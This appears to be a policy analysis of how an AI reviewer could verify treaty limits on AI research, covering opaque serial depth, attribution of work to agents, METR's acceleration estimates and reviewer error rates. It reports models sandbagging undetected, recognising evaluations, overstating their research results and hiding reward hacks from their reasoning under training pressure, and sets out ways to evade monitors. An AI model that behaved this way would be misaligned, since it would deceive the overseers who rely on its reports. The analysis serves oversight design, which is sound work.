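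A 10% limit would have caught the Transformer even in a small test. It might have missed the other large gain that depended on scale, which came from changing how developers divided computing power between a bigger model and more data. OpenAI researchers recommended one division in 2020, and DeepMind researchers recommended another, with more data, in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two work about equally well in the range OpenAI tested but diverge in larger runs, where the second gives a 3.7-fold gain at the 2023 budget. They also raise the possibility of methods that do worse than the old ones at small scale and better at large scale, which an effect rule would approve immediately.

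The reviewer could ask for comparisons at several sizes and look at the trend. Suppose a new method reduces the computing power needed by a factor of 1.05 at 10^19 FLOP, and this factor grows by 5% with every tenfold increase in scale. At 10^20 FLOP the method saves 9.3% of the computing power, which passes the test. At 10^24 FLOP the factor would be 1.05^6, or 1.34, and the method would save about 25%. But differences of a few per cent can come from random starting values or from better tuning of one method, so the reviewer would need repeated runs before trusting the trend.

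Savings from different innovations also overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined their innovations, they measured a 7.9-fold total gain, although the separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold. A regulator who multiplied the savings from every approved change would overestimate progress.

An agreement benefits in one way if the best methods outperform others only in large runs, because a cap on training then limits both the discovery and the use of those methods. Scher notes that people in the industry say many ideas that do well in small experiments later fail, so a serious project has to run larger tests, which are easier to detect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on this too much. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were scaling up and looking for such methods, and under a cap they would look for ones that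 suit small runs instead.

### Architectures: a ban on hidden reasoning

A ban on a kind of model design is probably the easiest for an AI reviewer to check, because the model won't run unless the code specifies the design exactly.

One candidate is a ban on models that reason in hidden activations, the numbers a model computes internally. Today's leading models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, in text known as a chain of thought, and developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why a Transformer has to write down any sufficiently long chain of reasoning. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and information about each token moves up through a stack of layers. Information can get from a higher layer back to a lower one only when the model writes a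 token and reads it again. The paper, whose authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, warns that new architectures could remove this constraint.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of thought, all else being equal. Reviewers under an agreement on AI research would rely on the transcripts of AI agents, which is a further reason for the agreement to require such architectures.

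A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how little outsiders can settle without the code. In September 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that Astra passes tokens through some layers repeatedly before writing anything, according to Kahn's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Developers have a strong incentive to go further, because looped designs have matched ordinary ones in some studies with 50% to 90% less computing power, Kahn reports. In *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability*, Redwood Research asks companies to publish regular, externally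 verified information about how much hidden reasoning their designs allow.

#### Reading and tracing the design

Raschka's *OpenAI Astra looped transformers* describes a small model called Nanbeige4.2-3B that runs the same 22 layers twice, so it works like a 44-layer model with shared weights. In the model definition, the part of the code that lists the layers and how they connect, this can be as simple as a loop with a count of two. A ban on loops would be a poor rule because a developer could write out the 22 layers twice, or build an ordinary model with 44 layers, and get just as much hidden computation.

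*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a better quantity to limit, opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of calculations between one readable point and the next. The researchers also published a tool that estimates it automatically. The tool breaks the model's program into elementary operations and maps how each one feeds the next. A person marks the points where the model produces readable text, and the tool finds the longest path from one marked point to the next.

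Operations that can run in parallel count as one step. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because a computer can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. In the paper's example, a tiny network with one input and two hidden layers of four units each has a depth of 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Calculated by hand, the depths of Google's Gemma 3 models range from 4,490 to 11,662. The tool gives figures about 28% higher but takes seconds rather than hours. It also needs only the architecture, so a reviewer could use it before training starts.

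Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* adapts the measure for company disclosures and gives a rule of thumb for standard Transformers:

depth ≈ layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ length + 17)

Here width is the number of values the model carries for each token, length is the number of tokens it handles at once, and both logarithms are rounded up. A hypothetical model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a length of 131,072 has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160.

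| Design | Approximate depth |
|---|---|
| 60 layers, run once | 5,160 |
| The same 60 layers, run twice | 10,320 |
| 120 separate layers, run once | 10,320 |
| The same 60 layers, run eight times | 41,280 |
| 60 layers, with 1,000 hidden reasoning steps before an answer | 5,160,000 |

Redwood Research found no open model with written reasoning whose depth exceeds 17,000. A limit of 20,000 would therefore permit all of those models, allow a little looping, and prohibit the last design by a wide margin.

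#### Where the check fails

Two programs can compute the same thing with very different depths. Mamba, an alternative to the Transformer, usually passes a hidden state from each token to the next, so its longest hidden path grows with the length of the text. A mathematically equivalent version has a far shorter path because it does much of the work in parallel. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define depth by the shallowest reasonable version of a computation, but finding that version is generally intractable, and their tool reports only an upper limit. A low figure shows compliance if the readable points are right, but a high figure doesn't prove a violation, because there may be a shallower version that nobody has found. The agreement could let the developer submit a shallower version and have the reviewer check that it gives the same results as the original.

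The choice of readable points leaves more room for evasion. Redwood Research describes a model that repeatedly converts its internal state into long passages of text and reads them back. If the passages are long enough to preserve nearly all the information, the model is still reasoning in hidden activations, which the text merely encodes. A tool that accepted the passages as readable would report a low depth. Redwood Research rules this out by requiring that the model learned to write such text by imitating material people can understand, and that nobody retrained it to use the words as a code for something else. A reviewer would need the training code as well as the model definition to check this.

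The settings can also change after training. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent…*, one experimental looped model rarely ran as many as 64 loops in training but could use 64 effectively afterwards. A reviewer who approved the training code would therefore have to check the number of loops again wherever the model ran. Counting loops for each token may not be enough. The forum post *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* points out that some looped models store results from late loops where the early loops of the next token can read them. Hidden reasoning could then continue from token to token while the visible text was filler. To detect this, a reviewer would have to trace a whole answer rather than a single token.

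The most serious problem is that a model with a permitted design can produce text that does not reflect its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning may push a model's writing away from ordinary language, because it rewards correct answers whether or not anyone can follow the steps. Training that penalises long or undesirable reasoning could also make the text less faithful. Neither kind of training changes the architecture. Redwood Research counts garbled text as readable because it wanted a measure that people could apply before training. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out five conditions for useful monitoring. A limit on depth can secure only the first, which is that the text exists and is necessary for complex reasoning.

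Astra may be an example. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that the model is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection. Yet OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The post on cache sharing describes a test in which several OpenAI models did long chains of arithmetic with written reasoning turned off. On the versions hardest to guess, Astra did roughly three times as well as the others. The post suggests that Pachocki's figure leaves out paths between tokens. If the figure is complete, a limit on depth would have missed much of the change. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear but thinks greater depth may have contributed.

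Experiments on smaller models also gave mixed results. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) gave looped models questions along with the correct answer, presented as the user's guess, and told them not to reveal that they had used it. They then scored how often the written reasoning revealed the hint. When a model with 1.4 billion weights ran for eight loops instead of four, its score on logic questions fell from 77.9% to 41.8%. Scores also fell on science and engineering questions, but did not fall consistently on the other five tasks. Looped models as a group were no harder to monitor than ordinary ones of similar size or depth. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) likewise found that models with hidden reasoning are not always harder to monitor, and that the result depends on the task and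 the monitor.

A ban on hidden reasoning would therefore be relatively easy to enforce but would only partly achieve its purpose. Inspectors would also have to test how well each finished model's text revealed what the model was doing.

### How consistently people and machines classify research

Biologists have disagreed about dangerous research even when reviewing the same papers. In late 2011 an American government advisory board on biosecurity unanimously recommended that two journals withhold details of experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. A few months later the board reviewed revised versions of the two papers and approved one unanimously and the other by 12 votes to 6. In 2025 a dispute arose at the US National Institutes of Health over which grants funded dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger abilities.

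AI models can be quite consistent when the question is narrow. Wang and colleagues used one to judge whether a piece of reasoning relied on a hint. On the logic task, it and two other models all agreed more than 90% of the time, though models that agree can all be wrong. But a judge can settle that question by pointing to a sentence in the text. A reviewer deciding whether a new optimiser would "significantly increase" general capabilities has no such sentence to point to in the repository.

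This suggests giving the AI reviewer questions it can answer from the records, such as whether a general-purpose training program imports the protein team's file, whether a method's saving grows with scale, or whether any run used the safety team's scores as a reward. People could then decide what to do about the cases that remain ambiguous, under a procedure the parties had agreed on beforehand.

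A more radical proposal would avoid most of the classification. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* describes a deal between the United States and China that would make almost all algorithmic secrets, experiments and training runs visible. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the plan's approach to research that one side dislikes: "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it." Negotiators could judge the optimiser or the hospital project after seeing the results, without having to define every dangerous method in advance. But by the time they agreed to ban a method, researchers in both countries would already know how to use it.

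## Checking a limit on AI systems doing AI research

A ban on automated AI research would spare the reviewer much of the trouble with code that serves two purposes, because the reviewer would need to know only who did the research. It would not matter whether the researcher wanted her new optimiser for proteins or for language models, or how much computing power it saved. The experiment would be legal if she had the idea, planned the two runs and read the results, but a breach if an AI agent did those things. The repository and experiment tracker might look identical in both cases, with the same forty lines of code and the same 384 chip-hours.

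Drafters would still have to define "AI research", as they would for a waiting period, and they would also have to define "AI system". Researchers have long used short search programs that try a hundred step sizes, choosing which to try next and keeping the best one. These programs choose experiments in a narrow sense, but presumably nobody wants to ban them.

### Who did which step

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments (including coding), running them, and analysing the results. It helps a reviewer to treat coding as a separate stage, because it leaves different records, and to add a stage for deciding what to do next.

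| Step | In the optimiser experiment | Records of who did it | How reliable they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Suspecting that a better optimiser would need fewer batches | Design document, chats with AI systems | Poor. People have ideas without writing them down |
| Designing the experiment | Planning two runs on the same text | Edit history of the design document, agent transcripts | Fair, unless she retypes an agent's plan |
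| Writing the code | Forty lines | Repository, server logs of what AI models wrote | Good, if the company keeps the server logs |
| Running it | Two one-day jobs on eight H100s | Job log | Good, if agents have their own accounts |
| Interpreting the results | Comparing the two loss curves | Agent transcripts, comments on the chart | Good for agents, poor for people |
| Deciding what comes next | Testing a larger model, then merging the change | Messages, and the timing of the next job | Poor |

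The records are best for coding and running experiments, the steps companies have most readily handed over to AI systems. Choosing questions and deciding what comes next are the most poorly recorded steps, though a person's absence there would matter most to anyone worried about AI systems improving themselves. Chan and colleagues mention an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts. A researcher who asks an AI system that question and follows its answer has let it choose the topic, and the only record of this may be one line in a chat.

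Even the good records need some preparation. Git takes the author's name from the programmer's computer, so an agent working on her machine may well save its changes under her name. An agreement could require agents to have separate accounts in the repository and the scheduling software, and require companies to keep logs on the servers that run their AI models. A reviewer could then search everything the agents wrote for the forty lines, whoever's name was on the change. The search would fail if the programmer had used a model on her own computer at home.

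### Code written by AI, and changes steered by people

Companies often publish the share of their code that AI writes. Chan and colleagues cite Alphabet's report that AI wrote 50% of new code at Google in early 2026. But this share is a poor measure of who is doing the research. A researcher can specify an experiment so precisely that the agent only has to type the code, and another can write all the code herself to test an agent's idea.

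It is also a poor guide to how much AI speeds up a project. If AI makes coding ten times faster, the whole project goes 1.8 times as fast when coding takes half the time, but only 1.3 times as fast when coding takes a quarter, because the rest of the work takes as long as before.

The share of changes that a person steered seems closer to the measure a ban would need, but a hypothetical example shows how easily a company could satisfy it on paper.

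A researcher tells an agent to make training cheaper. Overnight the agent proposes 40 changes to the optimiser, writes about 40 lines of code for each and prepares the tests. Company policy requires a person to approve every job, so in the morning the researcher reads through the summaries and approves all 40 in ten minutes. The agent runs the tests, drops 37 of the changes and writes up the other three. She reads the write-up, asks for a clearer chart and merges the code under her own name.

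The repository now lists a human author, so the first measure counts none of the merged code as written by AI. The job log lists a human approver for every test, so the second measure counts every change as steered by a person. The company would report the same figures if that person had done all the work herself.

A reviewer with the timestamps could detect this. Nobody reads 1,600 lines of code in ten minutes, and a person who was really directing the work would probably have rejected or changed something. But once developers knew that reviewers checked timing, they could tell employees to leave each page open for a while and change a word or two.

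A stricter rule might slow research even if the reviews were careless. Suppose an agreement required a person to spend two hours reviewing every training run before it started. The 40 tests would then take her 80 hours, or two working weeks. A company with 1,000 researchers working eight-hour days could start at most 4,000 runs a day, however many agents it had. The rule would have to count training runs rather than jobs, since one job can contain dozens of runs. Chan and colleagues propose software that tracks how researchers divide their time. This could provide evidence of compliance, though they note that it would raise privacy concerns.

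They also propose permission lists, which set out what AI systems may do at each level of human approval, including no approval. A reviewer can check compliance with these lists well. If a list forbids agents to start training runs, the reviewer can look for training jobs from agents' accounts, and the scheduling software can refuse to run them. A permission list alone would still allow the 40 clicks.

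### Unattended work and computing power

Reviewers could also measure how long agents work without a person. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), Udinmwen reports OpenAI's figures for what its agents can do alone. They complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks and 79% of checks on training runs, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. This variation is a reason to measure each kind of work separately. A ban would concern what the company let its agents do, which these figures don't measure.

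To check a limit on how long AI systems may do research without human direction, a reviewer could find the longest gap between two human messages in each transcript. A long gap does not always mean the limit was broken, since an agent that watches a two-day training run and restarts it after a crash may work for 48 hours without making a research decision. Short gaps can also be misleading, because a person may type "continue" every hour, or one agent may hand its work to another whose transcript starts afresh. The reviewer would have to join the transcripts and separate messages that change the plan from those that only tell the agent to continue.

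The use of computing power is harder to disguise. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reports that agents already control part of the computing resources used to develop the next versions of Gemini, Google's main AI model. The job log can show how many chip-hours went to experiments that agents started, but a researcher can start an agent's experiment for it. Use of the chips that run the agents is a better measure, because agents need computing power to think up and write out forty ideas, whoever later approves them. Chan and colleagues suggest that automation could shift a company's computing power towards running its own models.

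According to Udinmwen, AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, that would pay for about 480 of them around the clock, though a bill at list prices would overstate the number of chips in use. An inspector would notice a research team with that level of consumption even if every change had a human author.

A limit on agents' computing power would therefore be among the easier rules to check, but it has two weaknesses. Inspectors would have to separate agents doing AI research from agents doing other work, and Chan and colleagues say companies still need systems to classify their computing use. The limit would also have to fall over time, like the cap on training runs, because more efficient models can do more research with the same number of chip-hours.

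Companies could instead ask their staff how much AI speeds them up. Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, but a review by METR (2026) concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Under a ban, employees would also have a reason to understate the speedup.

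### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The remaining measure is the overall speed of progress. Adding an approval button doesn't affect it, because it depends on how good the company's models are and when they reached that level. METR tried to measure it from inside a company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the closest anyone has come to the inspection that a ban would need.

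Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

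METR also reports, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that Anthropic supplied figures on pretraining and reinforcement learning, its own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

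METR's main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they have risen since.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
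| The same index, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the third row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. All these figures are for well-specified tasks, where a computer can usually check the answer, and Lorica notes that they may not carry over to messier work.

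The index cannot show what caused the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. If progress is now twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

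The uncertainty in these estimates is a serious problem for inspectors. Suppose an agreement allowed AI to speed up research by no more than 50%, or a factor of 1.5. The main estimate of 1.9 would suggest a breach, but Anthropic could dispute that finding because the lower end of the confidence interval is exactly at the limit and the figure for all developers is below it. The measure is also slow, because inspectors have to wait for several new models before they can tell a faster trend from one unusually good release. It also could never show that a particular experiment violated the agreement.

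The measure did, however, show a speed-up that outsiders had largely missed. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there was a single jump, at the model called Mythos, and no change in the underlying rate. Adding the newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Any agreement that relied on this measure would have to give inspectors the scores of the company's unreleased models.

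#### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." According to Mowshowitz, the redacted material included an analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers learn that METR found no obvious barrier to further acceleration but can't see its reasoning.

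METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret it. Publishing all of it might therefore have led to more argument rather than a clearer answer.

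Anthropic's reason would apply more strongly to inspectors from a rival state. If METR's best evidence came from facts that would help a competitor, a reviewer that reported only its verdict would have to persuade the rival state without showing that kind of evidence.

#### Anthropic's own threshold

A dispute over Anthropic's reports shows how much wording can matter. In August the company publicly acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed a factor of 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and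 suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. After reading the assessment and Anthropic's safety policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed (quoted by Mowshowitz).

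Anthropic announced on 10 November, in an amended securities filing, that it had met the threshold. The policy applies if the company observes such a speed-up or expects one, and Anthropic said it was relying on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A company can reasonably act early on a forecast, but an inspector could hardly use one to accuse a state of a violation, and a developer that wanted to stay under a limit could forecast slower progress. A treaty could use forecasts to trigger closer monitoring and reserve penalties for what inspectors had observed.

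### Google's figures, and why they don't compare

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) appears to reach the opposite result. It finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and says that some parts of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved. The news site Decrypt gave the main figures in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

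We can't conclude from these figures that AI has doubled the speed of research at Anthropic and done almost nothing at Google. Google's 88% is a share of code changes, while METR's factor of about 2 describes how fast finished models improve, and both could be true of the same company. A change counts as steered by a person even if an agent wrote a week's worth of code from a researcher's one-sentence instruction. The other 12% might be important research or routine updates to old software.

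The two measures of speed also come from different tests. Each company has its own index, and a set of benchmarks that suits one company's models may show a jump that another set misses. Google judged its own progress, while METR judged Anthropic's. They also treated computing power differently, since Google used it to help explain an unusually good model and METR ruled it out as the explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. Either judgement may be right, but nobody outside the companies has the data to apply the same method to both. To compare developers, inspectors would need one set of tests, one baseline period and one way of adjusting for computing power, all chosen before anyone saw the results.

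Google DeepMind's own account soon became harder to interpret. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports an interview, published on 29 November, in which Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities. The article uses the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train, debug and improve their successors. By that loose definition, almost every AI company already does it. The October report and the November interview could both be accurate if AI's help kept progress steady while other sources of improvement ran out. A ban on "recursive self-improvement" that left the term undefined would have to cover the work described in both.

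### Agent transcripts as evidence

Chan and colleagues observe that agents' transcripts should make automated research easier to audit than a person's work. Companies can also monitor agents continuously, which human employees would not accept. For example, a transcript may show that an agent proposed an optimiser six hours before the researcher's first message.

A transcript contains two kinds of evidence. Software around the model records the commands the model runs, the files it changes and the jobs it starts. As long as the company protects that software, the model can't alter these records by describing its work differently. The model itself writes the reasoning and the summaries, so they are only as reliable as the model. A reviewer can often rely on the software's records to determine who did the work, but needs the model's reasoning and summaries to find out where an idea came from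 or why an agent abandoned one approach for another.

Summaries can also be wrong without any intent to deceive the inspectors. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye tested whether agents could discover a training method as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. The article's subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". A reviewer that read only the agents' conclusions might greatly overestimate how well the research had gone, and would do better to take the results from the experiment tracker.

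Agents may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model may consider this without changing its behavior. Still, if inspectors planted a prohibited task to see whether an agent would record it honestly, they could not assume that the agent would be as honest in ordinary work.

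Training can make the written reasoning even less reliable, sometimes by accident. Google disclosed an example alongside *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). In one small training run, which was not part of any production model, a penalty meant to discourage reward hacks (ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly) also applied to the model's reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's report, in which the share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

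Over the same run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. Counting suspicious words would have suggested a great improvement, while examining the solutions would have shown that the problem was getting worse. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. This was one small experiment, and the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end.

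A ban on automated research could create the same pressure. Suppose a developer's agents sometimes write "I'll choose the next experiment myself", and the AI reviewer flags those transcripts. The developer might train its agents to produce fewer flags, perhaps hoping to make them obey the rule. Some would learn to leave the choice to a person, but others might learn to make the choice without writing that they are doing so. An agreement could forbid developers to use the reviewer's flags, or the text of an agent's reasoning, as a training signal. The reviewer could check this in the training code, because the reward calculation has to specify which parts of a transcript it uses.

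## Measuring the reviewer's errors and acting on its flags

An AI reviewer can miss prohibited work or raise a false alarm by flagging permitted work. Inspectors can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. If the reviewer gives each job a suspicion score, someone has to choose the threshold for flagging it, and a lower threshold catches more violations but also flags more permitted work.

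### When violations are rare

Suppose a declared developer does 100,000 runs a month, of which 20 are prohibited. The reviewer catches 90% of the prohibited runs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore flags 18 prohibited runs and about 1,000 permitted ones, so only 1.8% of its flags are correct. If an inspector spent two hours on each flag, this one developer would require about 13 full-time inspectors.

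A second check makes a large difference if its errors are independent of the first reviewer's. If it wrongly rejects 5% of real violations and wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms, it confirms about 17 of the 18 real violations and about 50 of the 1,000 false alarms. That leaves about 67 flags, a quarter of them right, which one person could examine within a month. However, about three prohibited runs now escape each month instead of two.

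But two AI models trained on similar data may wrongly flag the same code. If half of the first reviewer's false alarms come from such code, and the second check confirms all of those, 525 false alarms remain instead of 50.

| Procedure | Prohibited runs flagged | Permitted runs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| Second check, independent errors | 17 | 50 | 25% |
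| Second check, half of the false alarms shared | 17 | 525 | 3% |

Shared blind spots also affect misses. Inspectors who worried mainly about misses could have both checks read every run and follow up whenever either one flagged it, which would give them about 6,000 flags a month. If the checks' errors were independent, both would miss the same prohibited run only 0.5% of the time, or about once in ten months. But the second check alone misses one prohibited run a month. If the first always misses that run too, one violation gets past both every month, ten times as many. Inspectors can't tell from the separate error rates whether the checks share blind spots. To find out, they would have to give both checks the same test cases and count how often both fail on the same case.

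Inspectors could also judge whole projects instead of single runs. Suppose the 100,000 runs belong to 500 projects of 200 runs each, and two of the projects contain ten prohibited runs apiece. Flagging every project with at least one flagged run would wrongly flag 87% of the innocent projects. If inspectors instead required at least seven flagged runs, they would almost always catch the two projects with prohibited runs, which would average about 11 flagged runs each, and would wrongly flag only about two of the other 498.

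That calculation assumes that the reviewer's errors on different runs are unrelated, but runs in the same project usually share code. One odd file could cause 200 false flags, and a reviewer that failed to recognise a prohibited method once would probably fail all ten times. The threshold would also miss a small violation inside a permitted project, such as the two-run optimiser test. Inspectors might get better results by having the reviewer read each project as a whole and give one verdict. If it still caught 90% of prohibited projects and wrongly flagged 1% of permitted ones, it would produce about two true flags and five false ones. However, the tests below give reasons to doubt that it could be as accurate with so much more to read.

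### An acceptance test

Inspectors can't learn the miss rate from ordinary use, because nobody hears about the violations the reviewer missed. They would have to plant some, which they could do by inventing prohibited experiments, each with a design document, code changes, job-log entries and tracker records that agree with one another, and inserting them into a copy of the developer's real records. The reviewer should not be told which experiments are planted or how many. Most of the records should be ordinary permitted work, since a reviewer that expects half the files to contain a violation may behave differently from one that expects 1 in 5,000.

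If the reviewer misses a fraction p of violations, its chance of catching all of n independent ones is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. A reviewer with a 5% miss rate would catch 60 out of 60 only 4.6% of the time, so after 60 trials without a miss, inspectors can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is under 5%. To show that it is under 1%, they would need 300 trials without a miss. A single miss in 60 trials raises the limit to about 8%, and inspectors would then need 93 trials in total, with no second miss, to bring it back to 5%.

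The trials must be independent. If the 60 planted experiments are variations on six methods, and the reviewer catches either all or none of the variations on each method, the inspectors have in effect run only six trials. Six successes support only a miss rate below about 39%.

More importantly, the figure applies only to violations like the ones the inspectors planted, and a developer that wanted to cheat would choose its own. Suppose the reviewer misses 5% of the ways a developer might present a prohibited run. A developer that could test presentations in private would need 20 attempts on average to find one that works, and it could then use that one every time. The reviewer would miss nearly all of this developer's violations even if it had caught all 60 planted ones in a fair test, and adding more random trials to the test would not remove this problem.

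Inspectors could reduce this problem by continuing to plant violations after the reviewer goes into use. Five a month would give 60 trials a year, and the inspectors could pay a separate team to make each batch harder than the last. If a determined team keeps failing to get violations past the reviewer, that is better evidence than random trials of how the reviewer would perform against a cheating developer, though no formula converts the team's failures into a miss rate. The inspectors would need to restart the count of trials whenever they updated the reviewer. They would also need to put a name on the planted records. If they use a real researcher's name, she should agree beforehand, since otherwise she could be investigated for an experiment she never ran.

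### How AI systems do on similar tasks

Nobody appears to have tested an AI reviewer on breaches of a research agreement. Scher gives no error rates for the AI tools that programmers already use to check code, and even low rates would not show that such tools can detect breaches. Prohibited code may run perfectly, whereas a bug often becomes apparent when the program runs, and the programmer who asked for the review wants to find it.

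#### Mismatches between papers and code

*SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) tested how well AI models find discrepancies between scientific papers and their published code, a task similar to the one a reviewer would face in comparing a design document with code. Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected 92 real discrepancies from complaints on the code-sharing site GitHub and from other scientists' attempts to reproduce the work. They then gave 22 models the papers and code and asked them to list the discrepancies. The two best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 46.7% of the known cases.

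The models' reports were usually correct. In 20 papers that the researchers examined more closely, 88% of GPT-5's reports were right, but it found only 51% of the discrepancies. Baumgärtner and Gurevych consider misses more harmful than false reports, because a person can discard a false report, but a missed discrepancy gives false assurance.

The detailed results are discouraging for treaty review. The models had the most trouble when the code contained something important that the paper left out, which is how an undeclared training method would look to a reviewer. They also did worse on longer inputs, and half of the repositories were under about 40,000 tokens, far smaller than an AI company's codebase. Most of the top models did worst on the newest papers, which they were least likely to have seen in training, and they would be even less likely to have seen a company's private code. Given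 only the code, without the papers, the top models found about half as many of the real discrepancies, so a reviewer may depend heavily on honest design documents.

Results on the same 92 cases improved quickly. In *Dude*, published in September, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4 working alone caught 54 of them. They then built a team of agents, some of which started from the paper and looked for matching code, while others started from the code and looked for a matching description. With a filter to remove trivial differences, the agents found 74 cases, or 80%, and made five false reports. The improvement since January can't be measured exactly because the two groups used different AI models to grade the answers.

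The filter worked much like the second check in the example above. Without it, the team found 75 cases but made 26 false reports, so the filter removed 21 false reports and one real discrepancy. GPT-5.4 agents may share blind spots, since several of them debating the cases found 55, only one more than a single agent had. Debate helped another model, DeepSeek V4, much more, raising its score from 52% to 67%.

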